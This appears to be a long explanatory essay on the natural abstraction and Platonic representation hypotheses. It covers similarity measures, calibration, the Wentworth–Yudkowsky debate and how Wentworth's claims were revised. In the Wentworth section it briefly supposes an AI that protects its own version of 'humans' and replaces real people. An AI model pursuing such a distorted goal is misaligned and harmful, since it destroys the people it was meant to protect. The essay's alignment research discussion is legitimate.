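With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, the score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore about sixteen times chance, but it also means the models disagree on more than eight neighbours out of ten.

The formula doesn't contain the width of either model, which is the number of entries in its vectors. Another popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), does depend on width. CKA starts with a table for each model. Entry (i, j) is the inner product of the vectors for items i and j, after subtracting the average vector, so it is large when the model treats the two items as alike. CKA then measures how closely the tables A and B match:

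CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²).

CKA equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Researchers call it a global measure because every entry counts, including those for items far apart.

Suppose two unrelated models produce random vectors with d independent entries. Each of the d² pairs of entries, one from each model, has a true correlation of zero, but in a sample of n items the expected squared sample correlation is 1/(n − 1). The expected sum over all pairs is d²/(n − 1), which grows with the width d. After CKA is normalised to lie between 0 and 1, the chance score for Gaussian vectors is about d/(n + d).

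| Width of both models | Chance CKA, 1,024 items | Chance nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Wide random vectors are almost all at right angles to one another, so each table has large values on its diagonal, where an item is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere. Any two such tables therefore look alike. In real networks the entries are correlated, which lowers this baseline similarity, but it still rises with width.

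Depth adds to the problem because researchers, who seldom know which layers correspond, score every pair and report the highest. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs. If unrelated layers scored 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 768 independent pairs would score about 0.56. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and this alone can raise their CKA scores.

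### Shuffling the captions

The remedy is calibration, which corrects a similarity score by comparing it with the scores that unrelated representations would produce. Gröger and colleagues create unrelated representations by breaking the match between images and captions:

1. Score every pair of layers with each caption matched to its own image, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle for all layers of the model, and again keep the highest score.
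3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 500 times. Sort the 501 scores, including the real one, and take the 476th from the bottom as the threshold. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. Count the shuffled scores that equal or beat the real one, add 1, and divide by 501. This gives the p-value, which can't be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002.
5. Calculate the calibrated score, (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the real score is below the threshold.

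Step 2 repeats the search for the best layers, so the threshold allows for depth as well as width.

Example – Calibrating two pairs of models

The raw scores and thresholds here are invented. Both measures double from the small pair of models to the large pair, but only one increase remains after applying the thresholds.

| Measure and pair | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
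| CKA, small models | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| CKA, large models | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours, small models | 0.08 | 0.013 | 0.07 |
| Nearest neighbours, large models | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.15 |

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability.

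| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, a version that leaves out the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that global convergence largely disappears, and proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which claims only that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. A comparison of video models with language models showed the same pattern.

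On CKA, which measures global similarity, all 204 pairs of models also remained significantly similar. The tendency for more capable models to be more similar faded, though on ordinary CKA a much weaker trend remained, with a correlation of 0.45.

### Links without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. Either difference could explain why one trend survived and the other mostly didn't.

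They therefore devised a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items into one network with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Across the same 204 pairs, this score generally rose with capability even after calibration. Its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968.

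You and colleagues take this as evidence that shared structure extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the two measures overlap by construction. The link from an item to its single nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, because it is the shortest way to join that item to the rest. At least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links are nearest-neighbour links. The result shows that agreement persists when the links must connect the whole set, but it is weak evidence about how distant items are arranged.

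The team also tested distances directly. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / t),

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a standard length for that model. A smaller t demands closer agreement.

| Strictness (t) | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Nearest-neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
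| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Almost 0 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter weight was bound to lower the scores. The trend with capability is more informative, because shrinking every score by the same factor would not affect it. For nearest neighbours, the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its score fell from 0.91 when distances didn't count to 0.74 at t = 1 and 0.29 at t = 0.0001, the strictest setting.

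The percentages in the table are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by 15% to 20% on average. A supporter could call that close, but a sceptic could answer that most distances in wide models are similar anyway, so a 15% difference might cover much of the range. To settle this, researchers would need the same figure for randomly chosen pairs of items.

### Translation without a dictionary

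Text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to find passages with similar meanings, provide a different kind of evidence. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a translator between different models' embeddings without using any pairs of vectors known to represent the same text.

The translator received vectors for a million passages from one model and vectors for a million different passages from another. It converts both kinds into a common format and back. Its training has four aims: a second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, a vector converted to the common format and back should be unchanged, a vector translated to the other model and back should also be unchanged, and translation should preserve the relationships between pairs of vectors. When the team removed the fourth aim in a test on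 one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

They measured how often the translated vector was closer to its true counterpart than to any of 8,191 others. For models built on the same base network, copying the vector without translating it already worked almost perfectly, so the informative cases are the models with different base networks.

| What the translator had to do | Correct match ranked first |
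|---|---|
| Translate between text models with different base networks | 82% to 100% |
| The same, for medical records after training on Wikipedia text | 1% to 60% |
| Translate to or from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions | 0% to 72% |

Guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time, so the high figures are strong evidence that these text models arrange meanings in similar ways. Jha and colleagues call this evidence for a "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis". But their claim is narrower than the original hypothesis in one respect, because it covers only models with the same objective and the same kind of input, which makes it close to the weak reading of convergence.

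The low figures are harder to interpret. Training was unstable, and the team kept the best of several attempts. Accuracy was 1% with only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, but 81% with 50,000. A poor result for CLIP may therefore mean that its representation is different, or only that the translator failed to find a match.

### What the results say about each claim

All four papers are about convergence, and both sides can fit them into their existing views.

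| Result | A supporter's reading | A sceptic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models are more alike (Huh and colleagues) | Better models of one world approach the same summaries. | The best pair shares fewer than two neighbours in ten. |
| The trend survives calibration for neighbours but mostly not for CKA (Gröger and colleagues) | "Approximately the same" requires agreement only on what resembles what. | Much of the reported convergence came from the measure. |
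| Tree links agree better than distances do (You and colleagues) | The shared structure spans the whole set of inputs. | Agreement weakens when the comparison becomes exact. |
| Unpaired translation works for text (Jha and colleagues) | Two systems' concepts can match so well that no dictionary is necessary. | The systems were similar to begin with. |

None of these results is direct evidence for or against abstractability, because a similarity score compares two systems with each other rather than with the world, and none of the four teams measured information at a distance. Two networks that each memorised every pixel of every photograph could score a perfect 1 without summarising anything.

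The scores can't detect discreteness either. Suppose one network stores a gear's rotation speed ω and temperature T, and another stores the mixtures ω + T and ω − T. If two gears differ by Δω and ΔT, their squared distance in the second network is

(Δω + ΔT)² + (Δω − ΔT)² = 2(Δω² + ΔT²),

exactly twice the squared distance in the first. Every gear has the same neighbours in both networks, the trees are identical, and CKA is 1. The measures would report perfect agreement between a network that separates the two concepts and one that doesn't.

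Another dispute is about what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that the Platonic hypothesis can mean that models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, or, more boldly, that they recover the structure of reality itself. It also raises the objection that larger models leave more room for accidental correlations, which might look like convergence. Shuffling controls for correlations that arise by chance in a sample, but not for regularities that are present in both datasets and reveal little about the world, such as photographers' habit of putting the subject in the centre.

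*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation as unmotivated. It argues that a "statistical model of reality" is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. Huh and colleagues' idealised proof partly answers this objection by giving models a definite target, a table of how much more often events occur together than they would by chance. But that target depends on the assumption that images and sentences lose no information about the events.

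### The same evidence, two conclusions

Two people can accept every number in these papers and still disagree, because the force of evidence depends on how likely it would have been if the hypothesis were false. Bayes' rule states this exactly:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

Example – Updating on similar representations

The probabilities here are illustrative. A supporter and a sceptic both start by giving the natural abstraction hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and both think that models would probably be similar if it were.

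| | Similarity if true | Similarity if false | Belief after seeing similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82% |
| Sceptic | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53% |

The supporter chooses 0.2 because they think that without natural abstractions there would be countless workable ways to arrange images and captions, and separately trained models would rarely arrive at the same one. The sceptic chooses 0.8 because the models have much else in common. People took the photographs and wrote the text, and the systems had similar designs and training. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often try to build human-like systems, and that available hardware suits some designs better than others.

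More experiments of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. The two 2026 re-analyses use the same 204 pairs of models, so they are not independent evidence. A supporter who counted the three papers as separate successes, starting from even odds, would multiply the odds by 4.5 three times and reach about 91 to 1, or 99%, which the data can't justify.

A better approach is to estimate the disputed figure. Researchers could build simulated worlds that have no small summaries, produce "images" and "captions" of them, and train the usual kinds of models on each. If the models still became more alike as they improved, the sceptic's 0.8 would look reasonable, whereas the supporter's 0.2 would look reasonable if calibrated similarity stayed near zero. To be fair to the sceptic, the images and captions would have to contain enough regularity for the models to learn something.

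### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right on this point.

Wentworth thinks a great deal depends on whether the hypothesis holds. If it fails, a faithful translation of a human concept into an AI system's internal terms would be very long, so engineers would need extreme precision to instil it. A system told to keep humans around might protect its own version of "humans" and replace the real ones with something that needs fewer resources. Attempts to read the system's internal activity would yield only loose correlations. Wentworth writes that a 99% probability of doom would seem reasonable to him in such a world. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have a faithful translation of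 manageable length, and the technical approaches to alignment remain possible.

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His 2024 reply to Wentworth's post was more specific. He expected some overlap on purely predictive concepts, and said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap on concepts tied to actions, and much larger differences on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals.

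Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept was "easy to understand". Ease is not a property of the environment, and an AI may have nothing like human effort. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. He added that this concept may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart. He regards human values and corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, as heavily reflective.

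Wentworth agrees that many human values are reflective. People care about their own happiness and pain, and about having some control over their own futures. But a commenter argued that a system that predicts people efficiently should still represent these values, because human values and behaviour both depend on what is inside human heads. Another commenter objected that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. The first replied that a good predictor would represent both, because people's descriptions of themselves also affect what they do.

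This argument is persuasive about what a capable system could know. It doesn't show that the system would use the human concept in its own planning, and the commenter didn't claim that it would.

Yudkowsky also wrote that more of the disagreement is probably about whether machine learning can reliably point a system at any intended goal, even when a short translation exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either.

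The similarity experiments hardly distinguish between the two men's views. Captioned photographs mostly show objects and scenes, which are at the predictive end of Yudkowsky's range, where he also expects some overlap. Yudkowsky is concerned with very powerful systems, but the language models in the 2026 re-analyses of images and captions date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. Other sceptics expect powerful systems to resemble one another but not people, so they would also predict rising similarity between models.

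### Experiments on which their predictions differ

The following forecasts are extrapolations from general statements by Wentworth and Yudkowsky, and either of them might object to the details.

| Experiment | Wentworth's view suggests | Yudkowsky's view suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how well systems share predictive, action-related and reflective concepts | Most concepts of every kind have a short translation. | Agreement falls steadily from predictive to reflective concepts. |
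| Train systems with different bodies in the same world | Their concepts for planning mostly match. | Their physical concepts match better than their concepts for planning. |
| Repeat the comparison with people as systems become more capable | Translations stay short. | Translations of action-related and reflective concepts get longer. |

Researchers have done little work on the second experiment. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), tests of convergence have mostly used static images and text, and hardly any have covered models that predict the effects of actions. Huh and colleagues noted in 2024 that robotics had not yet shown the same convergence, and attributed this partly to slow and expensive hardware, which limits the training data.

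Example – Measuring the length of a translation

Researchers train systems of increasing capability in a simulated world of objects and simple creatures, without any human text. Before training, people list 50 predictive concepts, such as "heavier than water", 50 action-related ones, such as "safe to climb", and 50 reflective ones, such as "confusing". They label examples of each in recordings of the world.

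For each concept, the researchers count the labelled examples a simple decoder needs to recover it from a system's internal activity with 90% accuracy, including in unusual situations. As a control, they run the same decoder on the raw recordings.

If the typical numbers are 20 examples for predictive concepts, 30 for action-related ones and 60 for reflective ones, and they stay about the same as the systems improve, that would favour Wentworth. If they are 20, 500 and more than 10,000, and the gaps widen with capability, that would favour Yudkowsky.

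A system that has never encountered humans has no reason to learn what confuses them, so failure on that concept from the reflective list would be unsurprising. The simulation should include creatures that can get confused, and the system's task should depend on predicting them. The system would then have a reason to learn the concept, but no human descriptions to copy.

Language models are easier to obtain, but they learn from human text, so finding reflective concepts inside one would give the two sides little information. Failing to find them would be more informative, provided the same decoder could find the concept "electron".

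## Does the hypothesis change its meaning when challenged?

Some sceptics suspect that supporters use a strong reading of the hypothesis to promise benefits for alignment, then defend a weaker one when faced with a counterexample. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth wrote that the hypothesis, if true, would "dramatically simplify AI and AI alignment in particular". That simplification depends on AI systems reliably learning nearly the same concepts as people. The weaker claim, that a few natural abstractions exist, is much easier to defend but of very little use to engineers.

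Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after medieval castles whose occupants lived on the pleasant land of the bailey and retreated to the fortified mound, or motte, when attacked.

To prove the charge of equivocation, a critic has to show that the same person made promises based on the strong reading of the hypothesis, retreated to the weak reading when challenged, and did not withdraw the promises. A change in the claim isn't proof by itself, because people ought to change claims that turn out to be wrong.

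### What Harwood reported

Harwood described a pattern in his conversations about the hypothesis and in the comments on his 2024 post. When he pointed out that many systems don't seem to converge on the same abstractions, the other person would agree that this was obvious, then discuss another part of the hypothesis without treating the lack of convergence as evidence against it. This confused him because most posts about the hypothesis state that systems converge, and he quoted three that do. He suggested that people stop using the name for a while and discuss what they think is true about the world.

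He then asked one commenter what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis. This commenter had argued that the hypothesis depends mostly on its claims about redundant information, not on convergence. The commenter answered that strong evidence would be AI systems' representations failing to converge when researchers analysed them in terms of natural latents, but added that the hypothesis is neither fully true nor fully false, and is "true for a restricted set of assumptions".

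The first half of this answer makes the hypothesis testable, but the second half could make it untestable again. Almost any claim is true under some restriction. Even "all swans are white" is true of some swans. A restriction is harmless if a tester can check whether it is met before seeing the result, such as whether a network learned from video. But if the only sign that a network satisfies the assumptions is that it converged, no result could count against the claim.

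Other people who replied to Harwood defended different claims.

| What the commenter defended | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Fully general systems use nearly all of a discrete set of abstractions. | General systems whose concepts barely overlap, or vary continuously |
| Systems converge under certain mathematical assumptions. | Systems that meet the assumptions and don't converge |
| Shared surroundings explain agreement better than similarities between minds do. | Similar minds in different surroundings agreeing more than different minds in the same surroundings |
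| Natural abstractions exist, and the counting numbers are an example. | Nothing |

These replies came from different people, and none of them is responsible for what the others wrote. The hypothesis appears to change from one comment to the next if you read the replies as a single defence. Harwood's title, *Abstractions are not Natural*, also invited the weakest reply, because it could mean that no natural abstractions exist.

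Erik Jenner and two colleagues noticed a similar confusion in 2023. They wrote that people sometimes conflate the claim that minds share abstractions with the claim that redundant information describes those abstractions, but they did not accuse anyone of doing so deliberately. One of the three later wrote that Wentworth seemed to mostly accept their division into separate claims. He recalled that he and Wentworth hardly seemed to disagree when they discussed the critique, yet he found Wentworth's writing on the project "wildly more optimistic" than his own views. This is closer to the charge that the hypothesis changes its meaning when challenged, because Wentworth appeared more cautious in discussion than in print.

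### "Basically proven"

The best-documented case concerns abstractability. After publishing *The Telephone Theorem* in 2021, Wentworth wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven", as long as his proofs held up and their loopholes weren't critical. He noted that he had not yet addressed the size of the summary, which is what the claim is about.

When Erik Jenner and colleagues objected in March 2023, Wentworth agreed that he had been a bit overexcited and had claimed too much. He said his intuitions from physics had led him to assume that there are few conserved quantities in practice, which he thought in hindsight was arguably not true in general.

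A gas does conserve only a handful of quantities. A one-terabyte disk left in a drawer, however, conserves about eight trillion bits. (This is still far fewer than the number of atoms in the disk, so whether it counts as a small summary depends on the threshold.)

This episode is an ordinary correction. Abstractability meant the same thing in 2023 as in 2021, and Wentworth withdrew only the statement that he had nearly proved abstractability. He could have evaded the criticism by replying that abstractability had only ever meant that conserved quantities carry whatever information survives over long distances. The theorem would then have proved it, but the word would have changed its meaning.

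However, the correction did not come until about a year and a half after the theorem, when three other researchers had worked through the proof. One of them later recalled writing the critique partly because some junior researchers had a rosy picture of the project's progress.

### The maximum-entropy conjecture

In his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposed a more specific claim about what abstractions look like. It concerns maximum-entropy distributions, which are as spread out as possible given certain averages. They have the form

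P(x) = (1/Z) exp(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₖfₖ(x)).

Here each f is a feature of the system, such as its energy, each λ is the weight of that feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Example – A loaded die

Suppose an observer knows only that a die's average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. That average alone determines the maximum-entropy distribution, in which each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the face one lower. The probabilities of rolling 1 to 6 are about 5%, 8%, 11%, 17%, 24% and 35%.

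A die that lands on 3 half the time and 6 the other half also averages 4.5, but its distribution does not have this form.

Wentworth conjectured that, given the natural abstractions, the low-level state of a system follows a distribution of this kind, with fairly few exceptions. The conjecture ruled out a great deal, just as the formula rules out the second die. If true, it would also have let a computer store a few features of a system instead of an impossibly large table of probabilities.

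Wentworth started from the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from the 1930s. Suppose a set of independent observations has a summary that keeps all their information about an unknown quantity, and the summary doesn't grow as observations are added. Under some technical conditions, the observations must follow a distribution from the exponential family. Wentworth extended the theorem to systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others.

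John Wentworth had rough arguments for the conjecture in 2021 but no general proof. In May 2022, he discussed maximum-entropy distributions on the AXRP podcast and published a post of heuristic arguments. His plan update later that year mentioned a proof. By March 2023, he had told Erik Jenner and colleagues that the proof was wrong and that he thought the conjecture itself was 80% likely to be false.

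This change is more awkward for Wentworth than the first, because in 2021 he called it an "obvious hypothesis" that the natural abstraction hypothesis implies a distribution of this form, known generally as an exponential family. If it does, the natural abstraction hypothesis can't be more likely than the conjecture, so its probability is at most 20%. Wentworth gave up the implication rather than accept that limit.

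He was entitled to do so because he had never proved the implication. The proof required the system to remain sparsely connected once the redundant information is known, and his argument for that step failed. No experiment had contradicted him. But he also lost a possible test, because he had hoped to program the conjecture and check it in fairly large simulations.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had identified another gap. The theorem assumes that the observations have a small summary, but Wentworth had argued only for a different claim, that a small amount of information makes distant parts of a system independent.

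Measurement errors illustrate the difference. Suppose somebody takes 1,000 measurements of a length, which is a single unknown number. If the errors follow a bell curve of known width, the average of the measurements preserves everything they reveal about the length. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, no summary shorter than the full list does so.

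Wentworth thanked Soares and called this "a great big gap in the current theorems". He said he had kept forgetting to distinguish between the two quantities.

### Formality and missing experiments

Wentworth defends his method by saying that he is still looking for the right definitions. He thinks researchers should formalise an idea only when they have found the right formal version, since a rigorous proof about the wrong definition doesn't help. For example, he expected that the final theory would have to cover finite distances but did not yet know how, so he wrote proof sketches that were only as precise as he expected that theory to support. He also argued that academic incentives push researchers to make their work easy to defend, which makes it somewhat harder to find the truth.

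Wentworth was replying to a critique by Erik Jenner and colleagues, which argued that vagueness makes a claim harder to refute. A single counterexample disproves a precise claim, and everyone can then ask whether the claim can be repaired. If a claim has several interpretations, a critic has to disprove each one. For example, if "most", "far away" and "small" each have three reasonable meanings, there are 27 versions to refute.

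Jenner later agreed that formalising the wrong setting is not very useful, but still thought that more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster. He also thought that most of the work on finite distances was still to be done, whereas Wentworth's posts suggested that much of the theory was complete. Wentworth conceded that Jenner's instincts on this point might be better than his own.

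Wentworth's defence is a good reason to tolerate loose definitions while a theory is developing, but not to make confident progress reports. The critics also rejected the statement that the core theory was "now 80% nailed down", a claim that is hard to reconcile with a search for basic definitions.

The critics make a similar complaint about experiments. They say that in April, September and December 2021, Wentworth seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. In September he felt "very close" to a program that would take in a simulation and return its natural abstractions. A year later, he reported that theory had progressed faster than expected and practice somewhat slower, and he himself noted that this combination can mean a theory is losing touch with reality.

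In his 2023 reply, Wentworth mentioned some simple checks he had run the previous summer on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He said he runs experiments to find the right answers, not to produce an impressive defence. This is a sensible way to guide his own research, but it can't settle a public dispute, because outsiders don't know which results he would have counted against the hypothesis.

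### Soares's review

Soares published a review of Wentworth's work in March 2023, after questioning him throughout a journey of about 36 hours. He shared Wentworth's aim, had worked on similar ideas, and was on balance enthusiastic about the direction of the research, but he found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming".

His main example was a theorem about redundant information in an infinite list of variables. F is all the information that survives redrawing the variables one at a time. According to the theorem, once F is known, any other finite amount of information about the system reveals almost nothing about variables far enough down the list.

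Soares did not doubt the theorem for the infinite case, but he wanted to apply it to windows, which are finite in number. He built an example in which the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones, so the theorem might not hold even approximately in a finite world. He thought a repair was plausible but couldn't get a finite version from Wentworth.

He also described a problem for any definition of a natural abstraction. Energy is a strong candidate because physics conserves it, so even a superintelligence would need it, or something equivalent, to predict a gas far into the future. The width of a window is not conserved, but a looser definition might include any property that an observer can infer from the surroundings, as when the widths of other windows reveal the width of this one. Soares guessed that "lots and lots" of abstractions would then qualify, and that a mind's architecture,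 training and goals would largely determine which ones it used.

If a definition of natural abstraction is strict enough that different minds must agree on the concepts it covers, it may include "energy" but exclude "window". Loosening it to include "window" may remove the reason to expect agreement. Supporters could therefore switch definitions without noticing, using "energy" to explain why minds must agree and "window" to explain why that agreement would be useful. This possibility gives sceptics a better argument than any single case of a supporter retreating from a claim.

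Soares also suggested a weaker reading, that Wentworth might hold some beliefs and separately have some suggestive mathematics, without intending the mathematics to persuade anyone else. Wentworth read a draft and answered "Nope!" His answer supports the complaint that he claimed too much for his theorems. But it counts against the charge of evasion, because someone who retreats under pressure would probably have accepted the weaker reading.

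### Progressive and degenerating revisions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos observed that scientists protect the central idea of a research programme by adjusting the assumptions around it. He considered a revision progressive if it predicts something new, and thought a programme also needs some of these predictions to succeed. A programme degenerates if its revisions only explain away failures after they happen.

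Lakatos also showed that changing a definition can be legitimate. His best-known example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a square picture frame does not (16 − 32 + 16 = 0).

A defender could save the formula by saying that a picture frame is not a proper solid, but this teaches us nothing about solids. Mathematicians eventually did better by finding that the hole causes the difference. For ordinary solids with h holes through them, and no holes in individual faces, the formula becomes V − E + F = 2 − 2h. This covers the frame and makes a new prediction, −2, for a solid with two holes.

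*Contrapositive Natural Abstraction*, a project announcement by another researcher, describes a plan to start from an overly general version of the hypothesis and narrow it "until it's true". Narrowing a statement until a proof works is normal in mathematics, though here it may look like changing the hypothesis to escape a challenge. The result is useful if the final conditions are explicit and real systems meet them.

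The table applies Lakatos's test to Wentworth's formulations, from *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (6 April 2021) to his translation theorem with Lorell (4 September 2025).

| Date | Formulation or change | What it newly forbids | What it stops forbidding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Small summaries are human concepts, and a wide variety of systems learn them. | Starting point | Starting point | None |
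| 2021 | Most human abstractions are estimates of quantities conserved over long distances. | A majority of human concepts that track nothing conserved | Nothing | Progressive, but too strict for gears and windows |
| September 2021 | Low-level states follow maximum-entropy distributions, with few exceptions. | Most other distributions | Nothing | Progressive |
| February 2022 | Abstractions are functions of redundant information. | Choosing the sequence of regions after seeing the result | Abstractions that nearby parts share but distant parts don't | Mixed |
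| By March 2023 | Convergence applies to distributed systems produced by local selection pressures. | Widespread disagreement among evolved or trained systems | Disagreement among handwritten programs | Progressive |
| By March 2023 | The maximum-entropy conjecture is probably false. | Nothing | Other distributions | Correction that loses content |
| March 2023 | Abstractability is not "basically proven". | Nothing | Nothing | Correction with no change of meaning |
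| May 2023 | A new theorem becomes the foundation. | Nothing by itself | Nothing | Neutral |
| September 2025 | Translation is guaranteed for natural latents if two agents make the same predictions and the other agent's latent mediates. | Failed translation wherever the conditions hold | Different concepts in agents that predict differently | Clearer but narrower |

The verdict for February 2022 is mixed. Wentworth argued that whatever information survives over long distances is a function of the redundant information. The reverse need not hold, since two neighbouring atoms can share information that travels no further. The new definition, based on redundancy, therefore rules out fewer concepts. But the tester no longer has to choose which sequence of regions the information passes through, although the choice of variables still matters.

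*The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023) provided the new foundation. In it, Wentworth wrote that he had relied mainly on the Telephone Theorem for about a year and a half. Replacing a theorem changes the argument for a claim, but the claim still rules out the same outcomes until somebody restates it.

Restating the hypothesis in terms of convergence made it easier to refute, even though the new version covers fewer systems. The earlier phrase "a wide variety" did not specify which systems counted, so a supporter could exclude any system that failed. The newer wording clearly includes networks trained in small steps, which are the systems alignment researchers care about most.

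None of these changes was a response to a system that had failed to converge. Several followed from problems in Wentworth's own proofs, as one would expect of a theory still being developed. However, the programme has not yet met Lakatos's full standard. Several revisions ruled out outcomes that earlier versions allowed, but Wentworth has not published a major test that confirmed any of these new predictions. He found the small summaries in linear networks before he made any of these revisions.

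Wentworth has not retreated to a weaker reading while still claiming what the stronger one implied. In 2024 he still openly defended the view that most human concepts can be translated into an AI system's terms at manageable length. The 2025 theorem supports this only for concepts that meet its conditions, and only where people and the system make the same predictions. A supporter who cites the theorem as proof that powerful AI systems will share human concepts would be making the mistake sceptics describe.
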